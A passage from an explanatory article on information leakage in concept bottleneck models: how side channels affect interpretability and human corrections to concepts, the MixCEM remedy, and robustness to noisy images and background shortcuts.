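A side channel doesn't solve the problem of supervision. Suppose the model mistakes a staining artefact for a sign that the cancer has spread. Every concept on the screen is right but the recommendation is wrong, so the doctor has no concept to correct and no indication of what went wrong.

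Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete concept set gives only a partial explanation, whether it leaks or not. But the clinic model that detects only spurs still fully explains its own predictions, even though it doesn't fully explain who needs a referral. A doctor can see that it doesn't detect screws and allow for that. With a side channel, the explanation of the model's own predictions is incomplete too.

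Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can rely so much on unnamed channels that it becomes equivalent to an ordinary network. They conclude that if the concepts are insufficient and no more annotations are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach with that dataset. This advice has a drawback, since the spur-only model misses 50 patients in every 1,000. Whether that is worse than an unexplained referral depends on how the clinic uses the model.

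Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that complaints about interpretability are unfalsifiable until someone defines the term. Barbiero and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, had proposed a testable definition the year before. Under that definition, a model is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs translated into human terms, reaches the same result. For the bird model, one could test this by showing people the 22 concept values and asking them to predict the model's answer. Whenever two photographs have the same values but the model names different species, people must get at least one wrong. Interpretability is then a matter of degree, and a side channel can reduce it by a measurable amount.

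### Testing the evidence

The overlap in weights is good evidence that L_int leads the label predictor to connect concepts with species sensibly, but it doesn't show how much of a decision comes from the 500 unnamed activations. For example, five present concepts with weights of 2 would together add 10 to a species' score, while 500 activations with weights of 0.1 and values of 1 would add 50, even though none of their weights would rank in the top five. The weights are also hard to compare because the unnamed activations have no fixed scale.

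The accuracy figures show that the side channel matters. One model is right on 73.3% of photographs and the other on 47.6%, so they must give different answers on at least 25.7%. The hybrid and independent models predicted the 22 concepts about equally well and shared most of their largest weights, so the unnamed activations are the most likely source of the difference. Debot and Marra propose switching these activations off, which would test this directly. They also point out that a model can rely heavily on the concepts and still rely heavily on the side channel. The overlap in weights is evidence only that the models rely on the concepts.

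Parisini and colleagues describe a similar limit for intervention performance, which they consider a measure of leakage with perfect specificity and poor sensitivity. In their view, a model that gets worse when corrected must leak, but one that improves may leak too. For example, the minimal bottlenecks responded best to corrections at the low and medium settings of γ, where more extra information remained than at the high setting.

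The claim of perfect specificity is too strong if people correct only some of the concepts. Suppose the clinic refers patients who have a spur or a narrowed joint but not both, and a hard model applies this rule. In a tenth of patients, poor image quality makes the encoder get both concepts wrong. The model's referrals for them are still right because the two errors cancel out. Correcting only the spur makes the model wrong for all of these patients, although nothing has leaked.

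### Corrections that do harm

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined the benign-leakage argument in October 2026. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts as the increase in average label error with the side channel held fixed. They prove that correcting the concepts can do any given amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The same side-channel value can affect the label prediction differently once a concept changes, as with the side channel that recorded disagreements between spurs and screws.

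Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the representation alone can guarantee that a model responds well to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. L_int helps because it trains the predictor on corrected values. If sufficiency holds exactly and the predictor is the best possible one for corrected values, correcting every concept gives an average log loss of H(Y|C,X). This is no higher than H(Y|X), the lowest average log loss that any model can reach from the image alone, so correcting every concept can't do harm on average.

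Localisation, as the formula states it, isn't necessary for corrections to work either, although Espinosa Zarlenga presents benign leakage as a necessary condition. The model with an accurate spur value and a side channel that detects screws is always right, including after corrections. The spur provides 0.76 bits about referral without the side channel, but only 0.23 bits once the screw is known, because the two usually occur together. The formula compares these two numbers, and the gap between them is large even though the information about spurs is where it should be.

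L_int doesn't address partial corrections, where people correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues found in experiments that it reduced the harm from correcting every concept but didn't reliably prevent harm from partial corrections, especially with incomplete concept sets. They therefore add a second loss that penalises any increase in label error as corrections accumulate. Training with both losses substantially reduced how often partial corrections did harm and how much harm they did, without reducing concept or label accuracy.

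### When the images change

In a strict bottleneck, once someone has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives only the corrected values, so image quality no longer affects its prediction. A side channel removes this advantage because part of the predictor's input still comes from the image.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding random black and white pixels to photographs. A CEM with every concept corrected was much less accurate on the noisy photographs than on clean ones, while an ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on both. Plots of the CEM's internal values showed that noisy and clean images stayed in separate groups even after all the corrections. The label predictor received vectors unlike any in its training, which they call leakage poisoning.

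They propose that, at a minimum, a model should be at least as accurate after a set of corrections as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. A model that relies on a side channel can fail this test because unfamiliar values in that channel can cause errors even when the corrections are right.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", then adds a residual that depends on the image. The size of the residual depends on how certain the model is about the concept:

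$$\mathbf c_i=\bar{\mathbf c}_i+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,\mathbf r_i(x)$$

Here c̄_i is the fixed vector, r_i(x) is the residual, and H(p̂_i) is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. At a probability of 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the residual, and at 0.5 it keeps none. This works because predictions on noisy images tend to be less certain, but the residual would remain under a shift that left the model confident. Training also penalises errors in labels predicted from only the fixed vectors and true concepts, and randomly removes residuals so that the predictor learns to work without them.

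MixCEM was the only model with a side channel that usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. On the animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's. But without corrections, on birds with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% and the CEM's from 74.4% to 24.1%. Corrections also require a person who can still recognise the concepts in the noisy image.

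A second test used TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which the background indicates the species during training but not in the main test. When the concept set was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM was over ten percentage points more accurate than a version of the CEM trained to respond well to corrections. When the set was complete and no concepts were corrected, a probabilistic model whose concept vectors don't vary with the image did better than MixCEM.

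In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts such as these backgrounds are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general weakness of neural networks. Side channels make the problem worse because a background that affects the prediction through a side channel still affects it after a person has corrected every concept. A side channel may even have to include the background to be sufficient, if the background adds information about the species that nothing else in the training photographs provides.
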